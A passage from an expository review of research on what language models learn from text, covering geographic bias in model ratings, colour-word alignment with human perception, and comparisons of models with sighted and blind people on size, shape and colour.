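Manvi and colleagues then asked the models to rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. A sound model would give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse. Instead, the ratings tended to rise with infant survival, a proxy for living conditions. For intelligence, the correlation (ρ) was 0.65 in Mixtral and 0.67 in Gemini Pro. The lowest ratings were mainly in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. As a control, the researchers asked about things that should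 hardly vary with location, such as body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the Sun, and the models showed little agreement about where these were high or low.

A high correlation is therefore a success for infant mortality and a fault for morality. Refusals also change their meaning: they are a gap in the data when the question is about coordinates, but an acceptable response when it is about whose residents are more moral. To take all this into account, Manvi and colleagues defined a bias score:

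B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model always answers and rates three places 4, 5 and 6, in the same order as their infant survival. Then ρ is 1, MAD is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and the score is 0.67. If it rates them 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 instead, ρ is still 1 but the score drops to 0.07. If it keeps the original ratings but refuses half the time, the score is a quarter of 0.67, or 0.17.

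Averaged over the five traits, the bias scores were 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2. The score is best understood as a measure of how much bias reaches the user, so a model with a low score may still be biased. For example, a model might give a first digit of 5 a probability of 80 per cent for two towns, with the other 20 per cent on 4 for one town and on 6 for the other. It will answer "5" for both, though the averages are 4.8 and 5.2. When Manvi and colleagues used such averages for GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation between morality ratings and infant survival rose from 0.10 to 0.55.

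Forced choices make it harder for a model to give a neutral answer. Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT for *The silicon gaze* (2026). According to the blog post *When Models Map the World* (2026), the model was GPT-4o-mini, which also takes images, and each query made it choose between two countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods, for example by asking where people are more beautiful. The model repeatedly favoured richer and better-documented regions, according to the University of Oxford's summary (2026). *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses forced choices, testing ten models with 100 prompts that give no grounds for preferring either region.

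A forced choice can reveal bias, but it can also exaggerate it. A model that slightly favours Norway will pick Norway every time, while a user who asks an ordinary question may never notice the preference. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not established whether a model that rates a region poorly in the abstract also disadvantages the region's people in practical decisions.

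### Less text, other languages or prejudice

A model could do worse on questions about Chad than on questions about France because less has been written about Chad, because much of that writing is in languages the model handles poorly, or because the writing is prejudiced. Each cause would need a different remedy, but most studies measure the gap without identifying its cause.

There is good evidence that models recall facts better when more text covers them. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears, which agrees with the link that Godey and colleagues found between mentions of a country and probe errors. On *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about events in 23 regions, models did better on countries with higher incomes and levels of human development. In *WorldBench*, internet search reduced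 the average error of a model from Cohere from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. This result, which comes from a single model, suggests that the model could interpret the questions about poor countries but had not stored the answers.

The amount of text about each country is hard to measure without access to the training data. Moayeri and colleagues found that neither a country's population nor its total GDP was closely related to the models' error for that country, and they leave the cause open. They also note that the World Bank's tables, which were probably in the training data, cover both rich and poor countries. But the tables may not be enough to make models equally accurate across countries if figures for France recur in thousands of other documents and figures for Chad appear in very few.

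Language may partly explain why East Asia had the lowest score in *GPSBench*, where all the questions were in English, despite the great deal of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text about the region. Perhaps the models don't connect what they learned in those languages with place names in Latin letters. A reader of the land-or-water maps suggested asking in Japanese to see whether the results for Asia improved. *TiEBe* compared languages and found similar accuracy in most of them, with sharp drops in Tok Pisin and Amharic, for which little text exists. So the language of the question seems to matter mainly when a model was trained on very little text in that language. These results don't show in which language a model learned a fact. Separating the effect of that language from the effect of the amount of text would require models trained on different mixtures of languages.

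Missing facts cannot explain ratings of morality or intelligence in the same way, because these ratings have no factual answer. Prejudiced text is an obvious possible cause, but the correlation with infant survival could also arise without prejudice. If most English text about a poor district concerns disease, war or crime, its name will be associated with unpleasant words even when no writer thinks badly of the residents, and a model asked for a rating may draw on that association. Either way, the rating is unfair to the people who live there. The large difference between Mixtral and Llama 2, both text-only, suggests that developers' later tuning also affects how much of this bias users see.

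*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its maps of bias towards countries looked much the same whether the prompts were in English, Russian or Chinese, which it attributes to training data dominated by English. On most tasks, the models associated Western industrial countries with credibility and resilience. But when the task concerned breaches of international law, powerful countries did worse whether or not they were Western. This result fits better with models repeating what people usually write about each country on a given subject than with a general preference for the West, since news about breaches of international law is often about the countries with the largest armies.

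## Comparing colour words in models with human colour perception

How different red looks from orange depends on human eyes and brains, which a text-only model lacks, whereas the distance between Lagos and Oslo is the same for any observer. Comparing a model's colour words with human perception therefore tests whether language carries the structure of an experience as well as facts about the outside world. The comparison is also convenient, because scientists have measured how different pairs of colours look to people and built colour spaces in which colours that look more different are farther apart.

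### From three colours to a score

CIELAB, a widely used space of this kind, gives every colour three coordinates. L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The distance between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance:

ΔE = √[(difference in L*)² + (difference in a*)² + (difference in b*)²]

The standard formulas convert the red, green and blue (RGB) values of three web colours as follows:

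| Colour | RGB | L* | a* | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 53 | 80 | 67 |
| Orange | 255, 165, 0 | 75 | 24 | 79 |
| Green | 0, 128, 0 | 46 | −52 | 50 |

The distance between red and orange is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. The same calculation gives 86 for orange and green, and 133 for red and green. The next table compares these distances with invented ones between a model's activations for the three words.

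| Pair | CIELAB distance (rank) | Model distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 61 (1) | 0.30 (1) |
| Orange and green | 86 (2) | 0.45 (3) |
| Red and green | 133 (3) | 0.35 (2) |

This model puts red too close to green, as a model might if it relied on how often the two words appear together. Kendall's τ scores the match by taking the rows two at a time and checking whether both rankings put them in the same order:

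τ = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of comparisons

Red and orange are the closest pair in both rankings, which counts as two agreements. The other two pairs are in a different order, which counts as one disagreement. So τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 for the same rankings, so scores from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

### Colour words in BERT and its contemporaries

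Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour terms in BERT, RoBERTa and other text-only models of the time with human colour perception. They used data from a study in which Americans named the 330 chips of the Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples, to give each of 18 one-word colour terms a position in the CIELAB colour space. They used a linear probe to estimate these positions from the models' activations. They also used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of the 153 distances between pairs of terms in CIELAB with the ranking of the corresponding distances in the activations.

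Both methods showed a significant correspondence. Static word vectors were also a strong baseline, so at least some of the structure comes from which words appear near colour words in text.

Warm colours, such as red and yellow, matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones, such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this with research on colour naming, which has found that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours. They also trace part of the variation to how people use the words. A model learns less about a colour from a term that often occurs in fixed phrases, such as "white wine", which refers to a yellow drink.

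### Naming colours after the space has been turned

A probe may find structure that the model never uses. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested more directly whether models use such structure, by having them name colours. The models were GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2, all text-only. Each prompt listed RGB codes with their names and ended with a new code for the model to name. The list always contained the three primary and three secondary colours, plus 57 colours close to one of these six. If the 57 were shades of red, the model had to name colours from elsewhere in the colour space, such as navy blue.

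Tables that pair colour names with RGB codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 could have recalled the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space. A quarter turn around the blue axis, for example, can change every code (r, g, b) into (255 − g, r, b). "Red" then goes with (255, 255, 0), normally the code for yellow, and "blue" with (255, 0, 255), normally magenta. The turn preserves all distances between colours, so red and blue are still 361 apart. A model that has learned how colours relate to each other can work out the new codes from the examples, but one that has only memorised the usual pairs should fail. In a third version, the researchers assigned names to codes at random, which destroys the relations between colours as well as the usual pairs.

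They ran a similar test on directions. Each example was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, labelled with the 1's position, such as "right" or "northeast". After examples of north, east and northeast, the model had to label grids for south, west and southwest. The rotated version turned the compass labels by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and swapped opposite words such as "left" and "right". The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct for colours or directions missing from the examples.

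| Task | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated labels as with true ones, and much worse with random ones. The GPT-2 models scored 6 to 14 per cent with true labels. Patel and Pavlick's text gives over 40 per cent for colours, but their results table gives 23 per cent. When the examples covered every direction and only the grid was new, GPT-3 scored about 45 per cent whether the labels were true or rotated. Yetman cites the rotated result as evidence against the view that language models merely look up stored answers.

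The control rules out memorised pairs of names and codes, but a model could still earn some credit by answering with the nearest listed colour. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", in the rotated space as well as the true one. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, scores fell but the pattern stayed the same. Copying from the list cannot explain this pattern, because the exact names were not on it.

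### Asking how alike two colours look

Other researchers give models the same kind of colour-rating tasks that psychologists give people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of hex codes (the web's way of writing RGB values) and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples with human ratings. For 14 colours, GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with ratings from an earlier experiment on people, and the other two models' ratings had correlations above 0.6. A map drawn from GPT-4's ratings showed the colour wheel.

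The "six modalities" of the title are colour, taste and four aspects of sound: pitch, loudness, timbre and spoken consonants. Outside colour, the best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The figure for consonants is better than it seems, because two halves of the human raters correlated with each other at only 0.46.

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images as well as text, so its results are weaker evidence that this knowledge comes from text alone. They argue that the images made little difference, because GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants, where images should hardly help. This argument is reasonable but indirect, since images could have improved the colour ratings while something else improved the rest. The text-only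 evidence therefore comes from GPT-3 and, less certainly, from GPT-3.5, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed.

A model could also produce sensible ratings by comparing the digits of the hex codes, without any knowledge of how colours look. For example, FF0000 and FF1100 look almost the same and differ only slightly as numbers.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested how closely such arithmetic matches human colour ratings. They used ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They compared the ratings from people with typical vision with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with plain distances in RGB and CIELAB.

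They also used a stricter test than correlation. Their method hides the names of the colours and looks for the matching that makes the two sets of distances agree best. It minimises a sum of terms of the form

(distance between i and j in one set − distance between their partners in the other set)²

and only afterwards checks how many colours it paired with themselves. In the three-colour example above, the best matching pairs the smallest distance with the smallest and the largest with the largest. But the largest distance in CIELAB is between red and green, while in the model it is between orange and green. The method therefore pairs CIELAB's red with the model's orange and CIELAB's orange with the model's red, and only green is correct. The two rankings correlate at 0.5, yet two colours out of three end up in the wrong place.

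| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation (ρ) | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

GPT-3.5 is barely better than subtracting RGB values when measured by correlation. It does somewhat better on matching, with 11 of the 93 colours correct, and many of its errors confuse similar colours. GPT-4 matched 85 colours, far more than either formula. Even the ratings of people with red-green colour blindness matched those of people with typical vision for only 7.5 per cent of the colours.

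GPT-4's result is the most striking in this field, but it is not evidence about text-only models, because images in training may have helped GPT-4 to interpret the hex codes. Kawakita and colleagues also showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that takes images, and it matched slightly fewer colours than GPT-4 did with hex codes. That comparison doesn't settle whether the training images helped.

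Colour names are harder to derive from digits, because languages divide colours differently. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues had people and models choose from 15 names for each of the 330 Munsell colours. The models received the colours as hex codes. In Russian, GPT-4's most frequent choice was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers most often chose *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26.

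On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's colour names agreed with people's at 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian. The text-only GPT-3 scored 0.39 and 0.35, while two separate groups of English speakers agreed with each other at 0.73. GPT-3 therefore learned something from text alone about where speakers draw the boundaries between colours, but much less than the speakers know.

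### Weak alignment, accurate classification

"Red" and "blue" are among the easiest colour names because everyone uses them in much the same way. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) studied names that people had invented on a website, such as "mathematically perfect purple" and "mysterious skyscape". They collected 953,522 colours with their names and tested three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Alignment between names and colours was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. Static word vectors again performed well.

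The same models did surprisingly well at comparing two such names. Given about ten examples, they had to fill the gap in sentences like "Rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", where the correct word was "darker". The models often ranked the correct word first among 81 possible comparatives, even for highly subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models learn some colour structure through language but cannot translate it into positions in a colour space. Part of the models' success could simply be because "darker" and "lighter" are common answers and some names contain a clue, as when the name of the lighter colour begins with "light".

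In October 2026, the same three researchers returned to the question with newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026). They studied five text-only models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, as well as PaliGemma2, which also learned from images. They took descriptions of colours in up to ten languages and averaged each model's activations over the words of each description. At every layer, they compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the colours in CIELAB. Their score is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

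Scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and falling by about 80 per cent by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the late layers prepare the prediction of the next word, which depends little on how a colour looks. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language rather than colour perception, and that this geometry is partly shared between languages.

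The low scores are partly due to the choice of descriptions. English descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the others, such as "dull teal". This helps explain why the result differs from that of Abdou and colleagues, who used only single colour words. CIELAB also contributes to the disagreement. Its designers meant it for small differences, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. For the much larger differences between most pairs of colours, its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.71 in Kawakita and colleagues' data. Models may therefore differ from CIELAB partly in the same ways that people do, although this can hardly explain scores near zero.

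In samples of 122 English descriptions, the colour geometry of Llama, Mistral and Qwen matched CIELAB best at layer 0, before the models had done any processing. At that layer, each token has one fixed list of numbers, much like a static word vector. The models' colour geometry, as measured here, therefore needs only fixed associations between words.

Yet a linear probe on Mistral's activations told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes for Llama and Qwen reached 95.0 and 90.8 per cent. An invented example with activations of just two numbers shows how this can go together with weak alignment:

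| Description | Warm (1) or cool (−1) | Food (5) or vehicle (−5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato red | 1 | 5 |
| Fire-engine red | 1 | −5 |
| Spinach green | −1 | 5 |
| Tractor green | −1 | −5 |

A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four colours correctly. But the distance between tomato red and spinach green is 2, while the distance between the two reds is 10, even though the reds look more alike. The distances depend mostly on the second number, which the probe doesn't use.

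Sorting colours into warm and cool is also a coarse task. A model can do it without placing orange between red and yellow, and often it only needs to recognise a word. About 62 per cent of the English descriptions in the main dataset contain a basic colour word, and a model can classify "dark green" as cool from the word "green" without having seen the colour.

Loyola and colleagues also claim that alignment with CIELAB predicts how well a layer does on colour tasks. In Llama, alignment and warm/cool accuracy correlated across layers at 0.70 on one dataset. But this was one of 120 correlations, of which only 12.5 per cent were significant, and about 5 per cent would be significant by chance alone. The paper's text also puts Mistral's peak in alignment at layer 6, where the probe did best, while its tables for English descriptions put the peak at layer 0. The link between alignment and performance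 is therefore much less certain than the findings that alignment is low and accuracy is high.

### The usual colours of objects

A text-only model has to learn the colour of a banana from what people write about bananas, since tables of colour codes don't provide it. Reporting bias makes this harder, because writers are more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow.

Paik and colleagues found in 2021 that the colours text-only models gave for objects resembled the skewed proportions in text more closely than people's judgements. *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, a blog post by the translation company RWS, contrasts their conclusion that such models do not represent the true colours of objects with the more favourable conclusion of Abdou and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a model can correctly place "yellow" between "orange" and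 "green" and still be wrong about which things are yellow.

Reporting bias distorts how often colours appear with objects in text, but picture-book texts, dictionaries and botanical descriptions still state that ripe bananas are yellow. Newer text-only models train on far more text than those of 2021, so they should do better, especially when asked directly for an object's usual colour. Common objects whose colour people rarely mention should remain the hardest.

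Studies of later GPT models can't confirm this for text alone. GPT-4, for example, also learned from images. *Estimating human color-concept associations from multimodal language models* found that GPT-4 estimated which colours people associate with a concept more accurately when those associations were concentrated on a few colours than when they were spread over many. It was also less accurate for abstract concepts, mainly because their colours are less specific.

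The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* describes a study of metaphor that compared the colours ChatGPT, colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults and painters associate with words that have no established colour. Colour-blind and colour-seeing adults chose very similar colours for new words and abstract concepts. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that the GPT model was just as consistent from one survey to the next, but its choices differed considerably from those of both groups. The study treats the model as trained only on text, but ChatGPT may also have been trained on images since GPT-4. If it was, the images were not enough to give it the same colour associations as people.

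## Comparing models with sighted and blind people on size, shape and touch

People perceive colour only by sight, but they can also learn an object's size, shape and texture by touch. For these properties, researchers can compare a text-only model with sighted people and with people blind from birth, who rely on touch and on what others tell them. Mistakes that blind people and models share may show what information language leaves out.

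### Putting animals in order of size

Text contains many hints about the size of animals, and some of them end up in static word vectors. How close an animal's vector is to the vector for "large" is a poor measure of its size, though. "Large" and "small" occur in much the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are similar, and an animal close to one is usually close to the other. *Semantic projection* (2018), an early version of a paper that Grand and colleagues published in 2022, relies on the difference between opposite words instead. The method draws a line from "small" to "large" in the space of word vectors and finds where each animal falls along it:

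score of x = (x · d) ÷ ‖d‖, where d = vector for "large" − vector for "small"

Here x · d multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (4, 5). Then d is (3, 4) and its length is 5. The vectors and human ratings below are invented.

| Animal | Vector | Score | Human rating of size (1 to 5) |
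|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Dog | (1, 4) | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Horse | (3, 5) | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Elephant | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The scores rank the horse above the elephant but are otherwise in the right order. These two animals are each off by one rank, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) ÷ (4 × 15), or 0.8.

Any pair of opposites defines a line. The same vector for "cheetah" might fall in the middle of the line for size and near the fast end of a line from "slow" to "fast". Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which features the vectors should contain. However, the method recovers only an order, so the scores don't reflect that an elephant weighs well over a hundred thousand times as much as a mouse.

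Large language models match people's ratings of things on features such as speed more closely than static vectors do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. They used the human ratings from Grand and colleagues' study, which cover 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed. For each combination, they gave the model the two items with the most extreme ratings as examples and predicted the ratings from its activations. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, or 0.80 without the two example items. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations, and the model did better than the best static vectors on most of them. It did worst at ordering clothes by age.

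These correlations also indicate how often the model would get a direct comparison right, such as whether a horse is larger than a dog. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the model would order about 67 per cent of pairs correctly at a ρ of 0.5, and about 81 per cent at 0.82. Ratings from two halves of the human raters typically correlated at 0.95, which corresponds to agreement on about 91 per cent of pairs. Most of the model's mistakes are probably between items with similar ratings, because a small error in either rating can reverse their order.

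### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists ask people to rate many properties besides size. The Lancaster sensorimotor norms are the largest collection of ratings for the senses and the body. They cover about 40,000 English words, according to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026). People rated how strongly they experience what each word stands for through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or feet.

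In 2025 a team led by Qihui Xu (unconnected with the Llama-3 study) compared language models with people on these eleven dimensions and seven others, including size, concreteness and how pleasant a word is. They state their conclusion in the paper's title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, the team asked four models, all now old, to rate about 4,000 words. They classed GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as text-only, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

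The models' ratings agreed with people's most closely on the seven other dimensions, which include size, less closely on the senses and least on the body. The order was the same whether the team compared each dimension separately or compared the similarity structure of whole groups of dimensions. Size's place in the top group fits the results for ordering animals. Language apparently conveys how large something is better than how much people use their feet when they deal with it.

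Some of the gap may come from the human ratings, because people agree less about actions than about senses. In Trott and Bergen's data, one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.64 for the senses and about 0.5 for actions. Averaging over many raters reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the highest correlation a model could reach is lower for actions. A fair comparison would divide each of the model's correlations by the corresponding maximum.

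Ambiguous words cause another problem, because a person and a model may rate different meanings. "Table", for example, can mean furniture or rows of figures. Trott and Bergen therefore had 283 students rate 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. Ratings of a word by itself mainly reflected its more common meaning. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context agreed reasonably well with people's.

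The models trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, did better than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on dimensions related to vision, particularly concreteness and how easily a word evokes a mental image. Ciaccio and Rinaldi take this as evidence that visual input adds something to language. But GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer, so images may not be the reason. Only training the same model with and without images would settle the question.

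Other results suggest that models lack more than what the senses and the body supply. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 was the clearest case of a text-only model; the others were GPT-3.5 and three later GPT models that take images. They then used the ratings to explain brain activity that a storyteller shared with 22 listeners. People and models differed most on how alive, emotional or social a word is, and less on perception and movement. By contrast, Qihui Xu's team had found that emotional ratings were among those that models matched best. The two studies measured agreement in different ways, so it is too early to say that either ranking holds in general.

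Developers can also train models on such norms. Trott and Bergen cite earlier studies that used them to improve language models on tasks such as recognising metaphors. A model trained this way is still text-only, but it is a poor test of what ordinary text teaches, because its training included people's reports of sight and touch in the same form that researchers use to test it.

### Which properties cause the errors

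Xu and colleagues tested which properties models get wrong, which overall correlations don't show. They used a large set of judgements in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. For a lemon, a rubber duck and an anvil, colour may be the only reason to pair the first two. If a plum replaces the duck, people are more likely to group by category, since the lemon and plum are both fruit.

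Llama-3 received a short definition of each object instead of a picture and had to supply the word, after a series of worked examples. Definitions avoid the ambiguity of words such as "bat". With 24 examples, the model gave the exact word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers compared its activations for the three definitions and counted the object least similar to the other two as the model's choice.

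| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| FastText (static word vectors) | 43.5% |
| DeConf (static vectors, one for each meaning of a word) | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.4% |
| Best possible, given how far people agree | 67.7% |

Llama-3 scores a little over halfway between guessing and the ceiling. Its lead over static vectors shrinks from nine percentage points to three when each meaning of a word has its own vector, so much of that lead may come from identifying which meaning is intended.

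Next, the researchers worked out which property had decided each choice. They described each object with 66 numbers that other researchers had derived from people's choices. Each number stands for a property such as "yellow" or "animal-related". For every trio, they left out one property at a time and recalculated the probability of the choice that people made. The property whose removal changed that probability the most counted as the deciding one.

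Llama-3 failed most often when the answer depended on colour. The seven properties with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white. Textures, such as a coarse pattern, came next, followed by shapes, such as round or tubular. In a separate analysis, predicting the 66 numbers from the model's activations produced nearly the same ranking. The predictions were accurate for an object's kind and use, and least accurate for colour. The activations also predicted an object's category, such as animal or food, with about 91 per cent accuracy.

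The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because people saw each object in a particular colour, while a definition of a car or a cup doesn't specify one. Colour may also have little effect on the distances between activations even if the model can answer questions about it, as in the invented example of tomato red and tractor green. Studies of blindness show that people can also know about colour but give it little weight.

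### What people blind from birth know about appearance

Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can perceive them. She also knew that milk is white and grass is green. This research contradicts the philosopher John Locke's argument that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the flower's texture.

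In its summary of earlier work, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that blind adults know that red resembles orange and differs from blue and green. However, *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which blind people's groupings of colours varied more from person to person than those of sighted people, apparently depending on each person's experience with colour words.

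Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it to judge similarity. Kim and colleagues report that Connolly and others (2007) found a correlation above 0.88 between blind and sighted people's judgements of how alike common objects are. The blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even when they could say that bananas are yellow. Llama-3's errors on the odd-one-out task may have a similar explanation.

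Kim and colleagues studied how blind people learn about appearance by comparing what 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people knew about common animals. Another 35 sighted people answered online. Both groups worked without pictures, using cards with the animals' names in print or Braille.

The blind and sighted groups' average rankings of animals by size and height were nearly identical, but individuals differed more. Sighted people in the laboratory agreed with the online group's ranking 81 per cent of the time on size and 62 per cent on height, compared with 50 and 30 per cent for blind people. Both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged giraffes to be taller than elephants.

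The participants also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of people in each group who put both in the same pile, then correlated these shares between the groups.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| How easily sighted people describe it | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
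| Correlation with evolutionary distance, sighted group | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with evolutionary distance, blind group | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The second row shows Simpson's index, which in its usual form is the chance that two descriptions picked at random use the same word. If four of five people call a pile "white" and one calls it "pale", the index is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6.

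Blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, which was by far the easiest feature to describe, and least about shape, which was the hardest. The opposite would be expected if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds, for example, can work out that they have feathers and wings. This works badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

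The blind participants' answers support this account. Half of them said that hippos have fur, a sensible guess for a land mammal. More than half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, whereas three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. In another task, participants picked the animal whose shape differed most from the others. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

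### Inference or word patterns

In a published reply, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) proposed another source for blind people's knowledge of how animals look. They showed that static word vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text carry information about animals' appearance. They compared animals by how similar each one's vector was to those of words for visual features, such as "brown", "black" and "pink". On this view, blind people can learn what zebras look like from the words that occur around "zebra" in thousands of conversations about other things, without having to remember a sentence about zebras or reason from the nature of mammals.

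Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that models, too, would learn appearance from text better by making inferences, for example from an animal's kind to its shape, or from the fur of lions to the fur of bears. They accept that a model might make such inferences implicitly. This narrows the dispute considerably, because static vectors already do something similar. The vectors for "hippo" and "lion" are similar because both words appear in texts about African wildlife. A method that associates "lion" with fur will therefore tend to associate "hippo" with fur, so the mistake about the hippo's fur is consistent with both accounts.

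Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed film and television subtitles and argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This weakens the argument from ease of description. Simpson's index measures how readily people describe colours when asked, but blind people can learn only from what others say unprompted. Because of reporting bias, sighted people may rarely mention the colour of an elephant. Kim and colleagues had considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. If sighted people do rarely mention animals' colours, the poor agreement about those colours is weak evidence on whether blind people rely on descriptions when they get them.

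The two accounts make different predictions about models. If word patterns are enough, a model's accuracy about an animal should depend on how often text connects that animal, or similar ones, with the feature in question. If the model infers features from an animal's kind, it should also be able to describe an invented animal once it is told the kind, and it should revise the description when the kind changes, even if the rest of the text stays the same. For example, researchers could tell the model that a "dax" lives in a river and eats fish, call it a bird in one version and a mammal in another, and ask about its skin. A model that relied only on the words "river" and "fish" would say it has scales both times.

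The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* reports a study in which blind and sighted people heard about unfamiliar objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one would be to have the same colour. The two groups gave the same answers. The researchers had invented the objects, so no one could have learned these answers from earlier talk about them.

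Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this approach to a model in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, in which one had a reason to be colourful and the other did not. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers.

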